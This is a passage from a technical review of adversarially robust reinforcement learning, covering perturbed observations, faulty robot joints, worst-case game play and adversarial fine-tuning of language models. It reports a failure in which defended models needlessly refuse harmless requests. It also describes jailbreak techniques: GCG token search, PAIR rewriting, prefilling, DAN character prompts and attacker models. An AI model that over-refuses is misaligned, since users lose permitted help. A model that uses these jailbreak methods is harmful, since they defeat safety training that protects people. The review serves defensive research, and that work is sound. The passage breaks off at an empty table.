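VALT-SOFT also has a gap between its theorem and its stated training target. The theorem applies to an update that includes the adversary's charge, but the training target leaves the charge out. In the example with α = 4, the expected value is 3.8 and the charge is 1.4, so the theorem's update uses 5.2 while the training target uses 3.8. Without the charge, the update is not always a contraction. If the three values change from 10, 8 and 2 to 11, 9 and 1, each moves by 1, but the weighted average drops by 1.22, from 3.78 to 2.56. Even after multiplying by 0.99, the drop is larger than 1. With the charge included, the drop before multiplying is only 0.56.

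This may do little harm in practice, because the adversary's network changes gradually and the update is a contraction against any fixed adversary. Training was stable on all four robots, though not because of the theorem.

Another theorem is that the improved policy does at least as well as the old one against a fixed adversary. The proof assumes that the policy can match its target in every true state at once. That is impossible for the car with a post in its lane, because an adversary can show it the same reading at two positions that need opposite actions. The adversary also changes after each improvement and may find a new weakness.

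### How good is the estimate?

If VALT's critic has learned how much damage attacks do in the long run, it should guide an attacker well. Nakanishi and colleagues tested their agents against eight attacks. One was a ten-step gradient search on the agent's own critic, and four were adversaries trained by reinforcement learning, which required dozens of training runs per agent. The tests covered two VALT variants on each of four robots. The critic search did more damage than any other attack in four of these eight combinations.

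Plain SAC's critic, which learns nothing about attacks, was a much poorer guide to which attacks do the most damage. On HalfCheetah, an attack based on this critic left the agent with a score of 3,424, while the most damaging learned adversary reduced the score to −51. For VALT-EPS on the same robot, the critic-based attack did more damage than the most damaging learned adversary, leaving a score of 4,647 compared with 5,216.

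This is fairly good evidence that stored transitions can be used to estimate much of what a real adversary would find. It isn't conclusive, because agents trained with only a consistency penalty showed the same pattern on two of the four robots, although their critics had not learned from attacked targets. VALT-SOFT on HalfCheetah is also a counterexample, because a learned adversary reduced its score to 3,584, while the search on its critic only reduced it to 4,480. Both variants' worst scores were higher than those of the consistency-penalty agents on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, but lower on Walker2d.

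### Both networks need the adversary

*Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier version of the method, with the same softened adversary under other names. SofA-SAC, the forerunner of VALT-SOFT, draws 64 random perturbations for each stored state and weights them by exp(−*V*/α), without an adversary network. EpsA-SAC, the forerunner of VALT-EPS, uses PGD.

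SofA-SAC uses a bell curve instead of a box as its reference distribution. The adversary may choose any perturbation but is penalized more for unlikely ones. This suits sensor noise, where engineers often know roughly how large errors are but can't name a strict limit. Random sampling works poorly with many inputs, though, and the paper warns against using the method for images.

Nakanishi and colleagues tested on HalfCheetah whether some of the benefit came just from training on noisy readings. In one run they raised α from 4 to 2,048, which makes the weights almost equal, and in another they drew only one perturbation instead of 64. Both agents scored higher without an attack but were less robust to the stronger attacks. The extra weight on harmful perturbations therefore caused part of the robustness and part of the loss in clean score.

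They also removed the adversary from one half of EpsA-SAC's update at a time. Without it in the critic's targets, results varied a lot between runs and the agents were less robust. Performance deteriorated when they removed it from the actor's update instead. In that version, the critic's targets depend on how the policy responds to false observations, but the policy is never trained to respond to them. Its responses stay bad, the critic's values fall, and the actor then learns from a critic that predicts very low returns almost everywhere.

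Nakanishi and colleagues think the same thing happened when they combined WocaR-RL with SAC. The combination learned two small pendulum tasks, but it collapsed on all four larger robots as the perturbation budget grew, even with tighter bounds than they used at first. Liang and colleagues had shown that WocaR-RL works with PPO and DQN, so the problem may be specific to off-policy methods with continuous actions. The adaptation may also be partly responsible, because the two policy losses given for the SAC version omit the consistency penalty, which is the only part of WocaR-RL's policy loss that involves perturbed observations.

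A contraction theorem applies to SofA-SAC's exact update, but the critic's values still diverged in two or three of eight runs on Walker2d. The remedy was to clip extreme targets and ignore the weights in the actor's update, so the actor was trained on random noise for that robot.

### What the acting agent sees

WocaR-RL never attacks the agent while it acts. VALT removes the extra episodes an adversary would need to learn, but it still shows the agent false observations for part of the time it acts. The table gives the share of the agent's acting that uses perturbed observations, based on the settings in the 2025 paper.

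| Robot | VALT-EPS, random noise | VALT-SOFT, learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 100% |
| Hopper | 50% | 50% |
| Walker2d | 50% | 50% |
| Ant | 100% | 50% |

The variants differ because their adversaries need different amounts of computation. VALT-SOFT's network produces a false observation quickly, so the agent can face its real training adversary as it acts. VALT-EPS would have to run PGD at every step, which takes too much computation, so it uses random noise from the box while the agent acts and PGD only in the updates on stored states.

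A half-and-half mixture generally worked well. On Ant, constant attacks from the learned adversary made VALT-SOFT's training collapse, which Nakanishi and colleagues attribute to excessive pessimism. Ant has 111 sensor readings, so a chosen perturbation can have a large effect. Like the Hopper agent attacked at every step, the Ant robot probably got too little experience of moving successfully.

Constant random noise had the opposite effect on Ant, making VALT-EPS more robust. The researchers suggest that such noise is mild enough to allow learning but still leads the agent into difficult situations. VALT-SOFT also became more robust on Ant when they gradually changed how often the agent acted under attack during training. They did not use such a schedule in the main experiments because it would have to be tuned for each task.

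In the 2024 version, SofA-SAC and EpsA-SAC acted on clean observations throughout training, and perturbations appeared only in the updates. Under the stronger attacks, EpsA-SAC still matched or beat a consistency penalty on HalfCheetah and Ant, but it was slightly worse on Walker2d. An agent can therefore learn a useful amount about long-run attacks from data collected without attacks.

The disadvantage of never acting under attack is less clear. Comparing the 2024 and 2025 methods can't settle this, because the later one also added a consistency penalty on most robots and changed how it searches for perturbations. The closest evidence comes from SAC-PPO, a comparison method in which a SAC agent trains against an adversary that learns with PPO. Nakanishi and colleagues found that the agent became too pessimistic to make good progress, especially on Ant, when the adversary was always present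 during data collection, and too optimistic when it was always absent. They settled on having the adversary present for half of data collection in this method too, but report no scores for the two extremes.

The optimism probably comes from gaps in the data, like the ditch, which the critic rates about as highly as the lane. The computed adversary uses those ratings to choose its perturbations, so it chooses some other perturbation over one that causes a turn towards the ditch. The policy is then not trained against the most dangerous attack. A real adversary doesn't need the critic, because it can cause the turn and observe the crash.

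Acting under attack part of the time adds some of these missing states, but it does not make the buffer match the current agent and adversary. The buffer holds up to a million transitions, and training on HalfCheetah lasts a million steps, so the last batches may still contain actions from the beginning. VALT can recompute what the current adversary would do in each stored state, but not which states the current agent would reach under that adversary.

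Nakanishi and colleagues do not resolve this mismatch. They propose adjusting the adversary's strength to the agent's progress and finding better ways to correct for old data, and they name offline learning as one setting where such corrections would help. With a fixed dataset, a trainer could still run VALT's critic and actor updates, which need only stored transitions, but could not collect the half of the experience that is gathered under attack.

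## What do recorded data fail to teach about disturbed actions and stronger opponents?

A false observation changes only what the agent sees, while a worn motor, a gust of wind or an opponent's move changes what happens after the agent has chosen its action. Suppose the agent chooses to steer the car left by 0.10, but a fault delivers only 70% of that. The car then turns by 0.07 and reaches a different position than it would have without the fault.

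If a disturbance δ scales the chosen action *a*, the executed action is *ã* = (1 + δ)*a*, and the value of the policy becomes

$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\tilde a)\left[R(s,\tilde a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

Unlike false observations, which change only the policy's input, disturbed actions and stronger opponents change the transitions and rewards, which the trainer can't compute from the network's weights.

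When a trainer perturbs a reading in stored data, the recorded action can still serve as the label, and the recorded reward and next state still match that action. But if the trainer changes the recorded action from 0.10 to 0.07, the recorded reward and next state are still the results of 0.10, not 0.07. The right response also depends on the fault. To turn by 0.10, a car that steers 30% less than commanded needs a command of 0.143, while one that steers 30% more needs 0.077.

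### Faulty joints in simulated robots

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, measured how much such faults hurt offline policies. They trained BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL on D4RL data and compared them with PPO, SAC and TD3 agents trained online. In each test episode, they multiplied the torque at every joint by a fixed factor, between 0.7 and 1.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and between 0.5 and 1.5 for Ant.

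They either drew the factors at random or searched for the worst ones with differential evolution. This search starts with 45 to 120 candidate faults, depending on the robot, and runs the trained policy with each. It makes new candidates by taking the best fault so far, adding a scaled difference between two others, and mixing the result with an old candidate. The new candidate replaces the old one if the robot earns the same reward or less with it. After 30 generations, the search has produced a fault tailored to that policy.

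The table gives average rewards over the three algorithms in each group, without a disturbance and with the adversarial one.

| Robot | Offline, expert data | Offline, medium data | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,533 → 376 | 1,733 → 649 | 3,039 → 426 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,814 → 595 | 5,536 → 3,281 | 7,187 → 4,180 |
| Ant | 4,467 → −1,280 | 3,980 → 1,711 | 5,641 → 1,427 |

Random faults did much less harm. The offline agents trained on expert data kept 64% to 72% of their reward, and the online agents kept 67% to 83%.

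Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline methods are more vulnerable than online ones. With expert data, the results on HalfCheetah and Ant clearly support this, but in Hopper both groups kept only about 15% of their reward. With medium data, the offline agents did better under attack than the online average in both Hopper and Ant. The online algorithms also differ a lot. On HalfCheetah, PPO's reward fell only from 6,822 to 5,985, while SAC's fell from 7,664 to 2,841.

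The researchers' explanation is that a half-trained policy makes more varied moves than an expert, so its data show what happens after more kinds of action. This broader coverage is probably part of the answer, but it can't be all of it. The medium-expert dataset includes all the medium data, so its coverage can't be narrower, yet agents trained on it did worse under attack than agents trained on medium data, scoring 1,817 on HalfCheetah and 1,459 on Ant. (In Hopper, the printed average is 700, but the three scores behind it average 462, which is also lower.) How the policy moves seems to matter too. The expert HalfCheetah policies earn about twice as much as the medium ones, mostly by running faster, and a fast gait may tolerate a weak joint less well.

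Ayabe and colleagues also tried an analogue of training on perturbed observations, in which they applied faults to the actions in the expert dataset and trained on the result. Random faults made little consistent difference. Adversarial faults cut the average score from 2,533 to 454 in Hopper and from 10,814 to 857 in HalfCheetah, even without a disturbance at test time. The altered records paired each changed action with the outcome of the original one. In the car example, such a record would pair steering by 0.07 with the movement produced by steering by 0.10.

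### Clean data first, disturbances later

An agent that can act again after offline training can observe the true outcomes. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, propose a procedure with three stages:

1. TD3+BC trains a policy on clean expert data for 5 million steps.
2. Differential evolution finds a set of harmful faults for that policy.
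3. The policy acts in the simulator for another million steps, with these faults applied with probability *q*, and learns from what happens. The trainer drops the behaviour-cloning penalty at this stage and uses ordinary TD3.

In the main experiments, *q* was 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for the other two robots. The table shows D4RL scores without a disturbance and under adversarial faults. The second column gives scores for agents trained from scratch under adversarial faults, and the last three columns are for agents that differ only in the disturbances during fine-tuning.

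| Robot | Offline only | Online from scratch | Fine-tuned, no faults | Fine-tuned, random faults | Fine-tuned, adversarial faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111.1 → 13.7 | 80.9 → 57.0 | 88.5 → 16.7 | 102.5 → 57.4 | 84.3 → 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6 → 12.1 | 34.2 → 27.6 | 92.7 → 41.0 | 93.7 → 51.7 | 89.7 → 55.3 |
| Ant | 119.9 → −21.0 | 34.4 → 24.0 | 127.7 → 32.9 | 134.2 → 56.2 | 130.0 → 91.6 |

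The combination outperforms either part alone under adversarial faults. Further interaction with the environment helped on HalfCheetah and Ant even without faults, and random faults helped more. Searching for harmful faults added a lot on Hopper and Ant but only 3.6 points on HalfCheetah.

The agents trained from scratch scored low on HalfCheetah and Ant even without a disturbance, so they had probably not finished learning to run. The comparison therefore shows that offline training saves online steps, but not that training from scratch would end up worse.

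The test probably overstates the fine-tuned agents' robustness. Its faults were new, but the search that produced them targeted the offline policy, before fine-tuning, so they are the worst faults for the offline agent and may be fairly mild for an agent that has since changed its gait. After longer fine-tuning with a varying *q*, the Ant agent scored 118.5 under the adversarial faults and only 110.1 under random ones, which suggests that the adversarial faults were mild for it. A search against the fine-tuned policy should have found faults at least as harmful as random ones.

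### Raising the disturbance as the agent improves

A fixed *q* may be too hard at first and too easy later. Ayabe and colleagues tried a linear schedule, which raises *q* by the same amount at each update, and an adaptive one, which follows the agent's score:

$$q\leftarrow q+\eta\,(\bar R_n-\bar R_{n-1}),\qquad \bar R_n=\beta R_n+(1-\beta)\bar R_{n-1}$$

*R_n* is the latest test score, and β = 0.9 gives it most of the weight. The step size η ranges from 0.3 for Ant to 1.0 for Hopper. On a scale from 0 to 1, if the score rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the smoothed score rises by 0.09, and *q* rises by the same amount when η = 1. If the score falls, *q* falls too.

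As long as *q* stays between 0 and 1, it equals its starting value plus η times the total improvement in the smoothed score. The adaptive schedule therefore makes *q* a linear function of the agent's current performance.

After 3 million steps, the adaptive and linear schedules gave similar scores under adversarial faults: 81.5 and 79.1 on Hopper, 75.1 and 76.4 on HalfCheetah, and 118.5 and 117.7 on Ant. Without a disturbance, the adaptive schedule scored higher by 21 points on Hopper, 4 on HalfCheetah and 7 on Ant. Ayabe and colleagues explain that the linear schedule's steadily rising *q* fills the replay buffer with faulty episodes, so the agent gradually loses the gait it had learned for a healthy body.

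The Hopper gap is weaker evidence than it seems. With the adaptive schedule, the agents' clean score was 100.2 after 1 million steps, 75.0 after 2 million and 97.5 after 3 million. A comparison at 2 million steps would have favoured the linear schedule. The researchers also chose β and η to maximise the average score over the same three kinds of test.

Fine-tuning also worked with another pair of algorithms. Under adversarial faults, fine-tuning IQL-trained agents with SAC raised their scores from −24.0 to 113.9 on Ant, from 4.9 to 65.9 on HalfCheetah, and from 15.8 to 66.9 on Hopper. On Hopper, however, their score without faults fell from 107.6 to 73.6.

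The protection depends on the kind of disturbance. Ayabe and colleagues also built an attack that picks a new fault at every step, using PGD to lower the critic's estimate. Fine-tuning on faults that last the whole episode lowered the Ant policy's score under this attack from 72.1 to 49.6, while fine-tuning against the attack itself raised the score to 97.1.

Those scores also show that the step-by-step attack was weak. An adversary that can change the fault at every step can also keep it constant, so the strongest step-by-step attack must lower the score at least as much as the worst constant fault. But the offline Ant agent scored 72.1 under the step-by-step attack and −21.0 under the worst constant fault. Expert data contain few disturbed actions, so the critic had presumably learned too little about them to guide the search for a stronger attack.

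### Are caution and robustness incompatible?

Ayabe and colleagues argue that conservative offline learning is incompatible with robustness to disturbed actions, which is a stronger claim than their scores alone support. An adversary picks the faults that most reduce the trained policy's performance, so compensating for them tends to require actions that are rare in the data, which conservative methods discourage. The data also contain no outcomes under faults, so training on them does not steer the policy towards the compensating actions.

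They state as a lemma that if performing well under the disturbance requires actions further from the behaviour policy than the method allows, the method can't generally be expected to learn them from the data. This is almost true by definition, so its relevance depends on whether the required actions are that far away. Ayabe and colleagues acknowledge that offline training may be enough if the dataset already covers the compensating actions. The medium-data results from 2024 suggest that broader data, or slower gaits, can make an offline agent partly robust.

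The argument also runs together the action that the policy chooses and the action that the robot executes. Rewards and next states depend only on the executed action. When the car with weak steering aims for 0.143, it turns by 0.10, just as the drivers in the log did, and the log contains the outcome. The conservative limit rules out 0.143 only because the trainer applies the limit to the network's output. A trainer who knows the range of possible faults could apply the fault first and judge the result:

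$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,Q\big(s,(1+\delta)\,\pi(s)\big)\Big]$$

The conservative penalty could then also apply to (1 + δ)π(*s*). The critic's targets could include the same faults at the next state, much as VALT's targets include false observations. All of this needs only stored transitions.

If the car aims for a steering value of 0.10 and the fault can change it by up to 30% in either direction, the critic must still estimate the value of every executed action from 0.07 to 0.13 accurately, and the expert driving data may cover only a narrow part of that range. Also, no single output compensates for both weak and strong steering. A policy with memory could infer the fault from how the car responded to its last few actions, but it would need training episodes in which the same fault persists.

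So the incompatibility holds when the data are narrow and the network's output is limited, but it doesn't hold in general. One experiment suggests that the missing outcomes did more damage than the limit on the network's output. When the trainer kept the behaviour-cloning penalty during fine-tuning, the agents learned more slowly but ended up only slightly worse. This evidence is indirect, because by then the penalty mostly kept the policy close to its own recent actions instead of the expert's.

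### Lucky wins against weak opponents

An opponent's move is also a disturbance that changes what happens next. Unlike the faults, it may already be in the data, because recorded games contain both sides' moves. However, the recorded opponent may have played badly.

This matters most for the Decision Transformer, which treats reinforcement learning as supervised prediction. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the recorded action from the history, the current state and the return-to-go, which is the sum of rewards from that point to the end of the episode. At test time, the user specifies a high return, and the network outputs the action that usually preceded such a return in the data.

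Suppose the car has to join a busy road. It can pull out or wait, and then another driver either gives way or blocks it. In the log, the other driver gives way nine times out of ten.

| Car's move | Other driver gives way | Other driver blocks | Average in the log | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out | 10 | −10 | 8 | −10 |
| Wait | 6 | 4 | 5.8 | 4 |

When the user enters a target return of 10, the network pulls out, because every logged episode with that return began with pulling out. Replacing each return with the average for its move does not help, because pulling out still averages 8 and the other move averages 5.8. Against a driver who always blocks, pulling out earns the car −10, while the other move would have earned 4.

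*Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (ARDT; Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) fixes this by replacing each recorded return with an estimate of the worst case, which is −10 for pulling out and 4 for waiting. Waiting now has the highest returns in the relabelled data, so the network waits. The transformer's training stays the same.

In longer games, the opponent's best reply depends on what the agent can do afterwards, so the estimate alternates between the two players:

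$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\min_{\bar a\in D}\Big(r+\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'\in D}\tilde Q(s',a')\big]\Big)$$

Here *ā* is the opponent's move, and both the minimum and the maximum run only over moves that appear in the data. WocaR-RL uses a similar minimum but can compute the adversary's options from the policy network, whereas ARDT has to take them from the data.

ARDT approximates the minimum with expectile regression, which uses a squared loss that weights overestimates and underestimates differently. At the paper's setting of α = 0.01, an overestimate counts 99 times as much as an underestimate of the same size. For the joining car, this gives about −8.3 for pulling out and 4.2 for waiting, close to the true worst cases. At α = 0.5, both errors count equally and the estimate is the ordinary average.

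### How much of the opponent's play must the data contain?

If no driver in the log ever blocked, the estimate for pulling out would be 10, and ARDT would make the same mistake as the ordinary transformer. Blocking must also be common enough in the log. If the other driver blocked in 1% of episodes, the estimates would be 0 for pulling out and 5 for waiting, and the car would still wait. Below about 0.3%, the estimate for pulling out would be higher than the estimate for waiting. A smaller α lowers this threshold, but the estimate then depends on very few records.

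Tang and colleagues first tested ARDT on three small games, using 100,000 random playthroughs that covered every possible course of play. ARDT reached the best guaranteed return in all three. In the simplest game, the agent has two moves, with worst-case returns of 0 and 1. With a target return of 6, the maximum, the ordinary transformer chose the safer move (worst case 1) with probability 0.46, a version trained on average returns chose it with probability 0.0002, and ARDT chose it with probability 0.9994.

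Entering a lower target return is not a reliable substitute. In the second game, a gamble, a return of 1 could come from a safe option or from a lucky result with a risky option that could also lose 6. The ordinary transformer sometimes chose the risky option because both outcomes appear in the log as a return of 1.

Connect Four shows what happens when the data cover only part of a game. The dataset had a million moves from a mixture of near-random and near-perfect play, a tiny sample of the game's trillions of positions. The table gives the first player's average result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A "70% optimal" opponent makes the best move 70% of the time and a random one otherwise. ESPER is the earlier method that uses average returns.

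| Opponent | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% optimal | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% optimal | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% optimal | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% optimal | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

ARDT's advantage is largest against the 70% opponent, where worst-case labels should help most. But it lost every game to a perfect opponent, even though the first player in Connect Four can always force a win. The worst case in the data was evidently far from the true worst case. The smallest α also made ARDT too cautious against an opponent who often blunders.

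In tests on simulated robots, the adversary added its own force to the robot's joints. Tang and colleagues measured each method's worst return against eight such adversaries. ARDT did best on five of nine datasets, including all three for Hopper, where it scored 478 on the least random data, compared with 112 for the ordinary transformer. This lead is not very stable, since ARDT did best on only three of the nine datasets in a variant where the networks could also see the adversary's past actions.

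The worst-case estimates for the robots were also incomplete. Each round of regression carries information about the end of an episode only a little further back, so 50 rounds are too few for episodes of 1,000 steps. ARDT ran no attacks during its own training, but much of its data came from agents that had already trained against an adversary online.

### When the luck is in the environment

ARDT can separate good moves from an opponent's mistakes, but it can confuse good moves with random luck. Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, give a game in which a safe move always pays 8. After the risky move, the opponent's best reply leads to a state worth 5 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 15 with probability 0.1. The risky move is therefore worth

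$$0.9\times5+0.1\times15=6$$

ARDT rates it above 8. The regression that finds the agent's best next move favours the highest values, and it doesn't distinguish a 15 that came from the agent's choice from a 15 that came from a lucky transition. In effect, it takes a maximum over luck as well as over the agent's choices. With α = 0.01 and random play in the data, the estimate is around 12.

The corrected method, CART, splits this step in two. One network learns the value of the agent's best move in each state, and a second fits an ordinary average over the states that may follow. CART takes the minimum over the opponent's replies only after this averaging. It rates the risky move at 6 and chooses the safe one. In five small games with random transitions, CART had the highest average return against a perfect opponent. The data for those games again covered every possible course of play, so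 the results don't show how well CART works when strong replies are missing from the data.

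## Does adversarial training during fine-tuning work for language models?

Developers first fine-tune a language model on stored answers, which is a form of behaviour cloning. They then train it further, either on preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better) or with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a judge scores them.

The behaviour policy is whoever wrote the stored answers. Transitions in a chat are deterministic, because each action is a token, and adding it to the text so far always gives the same longer text. Stored data therefore can't misrepresent the outcome of an action, as they did with faulty robot joints. But the data lack the prompts that an attacker will write and the answers that the model would give to them.

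A jailbreak rewords or extends a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse it answers anyway. The underlying request doesn't change, so the refusal in the training data is still the right label, just as a recorded steering angle is still right when the sensor reading is perturbed.

### Perturbing vectors instead of words

Text has no obvious counterpart to a small change in a pixel. If an attacker can add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possibilities. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to choose candidate replacement tokens and then tests them. R2D2, an early defence, ran GCG during training, which took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model for each adversarial prompt.

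Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the search over tokens. A language model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. Their method, CAT, adds a perturbation δ of length at most ε to each embedding in a harmful prompt *x*. Ten gradient steps look for the δ that makes a stored harmful answer *ŷ* most likely, and the trainer then minimises

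$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log p(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term makes the stored safe answer *y* more likely and the harmful one less likely. The second keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary prompts and answers. The model generates no text during training.

Suppose the safe answer has probability 0.2 under the perturbation and the harmful one 0.3. The first part of the loss is then −ln 0.2 + ln 0.3, or about 0.41. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.1, this part falls to −1.61. However, it has no minimum. Lowering the harmful probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ reduces the loss as much as lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01, although the first change is useless in practice. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost switch off each part of the loss once it passes a set value.

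Their second method, CAPO, builds a stopping point into the loss:

$$L=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

Here *p*₀ is the original model, which sees the clean prompt. With β = 0.25, the target for *h* is 2, so the trained model should favour the safe answer over the harmful one about 7.4 times as strongly as the original did. The loss penalises going past the target as much as falling short of it, which discourages the model from drifting further. CAPO needs no ordinary examples.

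| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to find one adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes for the whole training run | 165.6 million | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per weight update | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The paper's headline saving, a factor of 299, is the one for CAPO. For CAT the same figures give a factor of about 700.

### Does the protection carry over to real text?

A perturbed embedding usually matches no token, and the tokens an attacker adds need not be close to anything in the original prompt. Unlike the boxes around game frames, the training perturbations therefore don't include the attacks that matter, so only experiments can show whether this training helps.

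Adversarial training during fine-tuning often works. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded against the model Zephyr 10% of the time after training with CAT and 40% of the time after training with R2D2. CAT also made Phi-3-mini and Mistral more robust on average, but PAIR still often succeeded against both. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted all the attacks in the main tests. Those tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%.

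When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with CAPO's loss but no perturbations, it became no more robust, so the perturbations are essential. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation rests on only four models, too few to justify substituting one attack for the other.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation. They study a simplified transformer that reads worked examples of a linear regression problem in its prompt and predicts the next answer. They prove an upper bound on its error when an attacker alters the last few examples, and the bound falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. But the inputs in this model are continuous vectors even before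 the embedding step, so the analysis leaves out the gap between vectors and words, which is the puzzling part.

The theoretical bound is smallest when the embedding matrix stretches all directions by similar amounts, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on uneven stretching to CAT's loss. They report a better balance of robustness and usefulness across six language models and six attacks.

### Perturbing the hidden activations

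Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a first part *f*, which produces hidden activations, and a second part *g*, which turns them into an answer. The adversary looks for the perturbation that best produces the harmful answer, and the trainer teaches the model to give the safe one:

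$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big),\qquad \min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

They perturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt positions. The reasoning is that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so a small change there may imitate a whole class of attacks instead of one wording.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on stored refusals, with and without embedding perturbations. The GCG attack succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model, 3.9% after fine-tuning on refusals alone and 0.9% when perturbations were added. The PAIR attack's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% after fine-tuning on refusals alone, but fell to 3.3% with perturbations. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, which puts the model in a state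 that doesn't appear in the stored refusals. This attack succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after fine-tuning on refusals alone and 6.8% with perturbations.

The combined method took 9 times as many passes as fine-tuning on refusals, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The combined method lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also report that latent perturbations helped remove backdoors, which are harmful responses to a secret trigger, even when the trainer didn't know the trigger and so couldn't include it in the training data.

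### The cost in needless refusals

A language model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak, just as a policy that ignored its observations would act the same however they were perturbed. R2D2 moved its Zephyr model partway towards refusing everything. The model refused to tell a story when the request was a command, but agreed when the user asked politely. It also answered harmful requests if they were polite. Nearly all the harmful prompts in its training data were commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing.

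Xhonneux and colleagues found that their own models also refused harmless commands, though CAT and CAPO refused far fewer than R2D2 did. They also show that earlier tests missed the problem because standard knowledge tests leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. A model can therefore refuse most requests in chat without its test scores falling.

The perturbation budget, ε, partly controls this trade-off. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different settings and found that larger values of ε made the model more robust but less useful. At one extreme, a model was highly robust but had no useful ability left.

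Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast, found that their Llama 3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests that another model had written in the style of the harmful ones. But they counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, so a useless answer without such a phrase would have counted as compliance.

### An attacker that writes new prompts

In the online alternative, a second language model plays the attacker, and the defender learns from its own answers. Each round has four steps:

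1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its intent.
2. The defender answers the rewritten request.
3. A judge model decides whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning updates both players.

The attacker also scores when the defender refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

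In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use one network as both attacker and defender. They prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. This theorem is less informative than their experiments, because it doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and a model that refuses everything would also satisfy its conclusion.

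*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trains the attacker and defender as separate networks, because a model that can write harmful attacks is hard to make safe as a defender. Its method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker only when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender write nonsense.

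On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame cut the success rate of PAIR attacks from 45.0% to 7.2%. It cut the success rate of GCG attacks, which usually add unreadable text, only from 61.6% to 25.3%. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame for attacks written in ordinary language, the kind its attacker writes during training.

Needless refusals remained a problem, and measuring them takes more than one test. The share of harmless requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on WildJailbreak, which includes harmless prompts made to look like attacks, but rose from 84.4% to 88.0% on XSTest, a set of plain harmless questions that sound dangerous.

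AdvGame's success depends less on the attacker's learning than one might expect from a game. When the attacker learned only to use the right output format, HarmBench attacks on Qwen succeeded 5.1% of the time, compared with 4.7% when the attacker kept improving and 31.6% for the original model. The difference was larger on WildJailbreak, at 16.6% compared with 8.5% when the attacker kept improving.

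The version of the model that generated the training text mattered more. AdvGame samples from a moving average of recent weights, so its behaviour policy lags slightly behind the policy being trained. When Paulus and colleagues sampled from the current weights instead, attack success rose to 19.9% on HarmBench and 49.5% on WildJailbreak. Slightly old data therefore did no harm here and seem to have made training more stable.

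### Stored-data and online training on the same model

Liu and colleagues compared their self-play method with latent adversarial training and with circuit breakers, another method that works on stored text. Circuit breakers change the model's internal activations when it processes harmful content, without using adversarial perturbations. The first three columns of figures give attack success rates, and the last gives the win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions. DAN is a collection of prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules.

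| Base model and training | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
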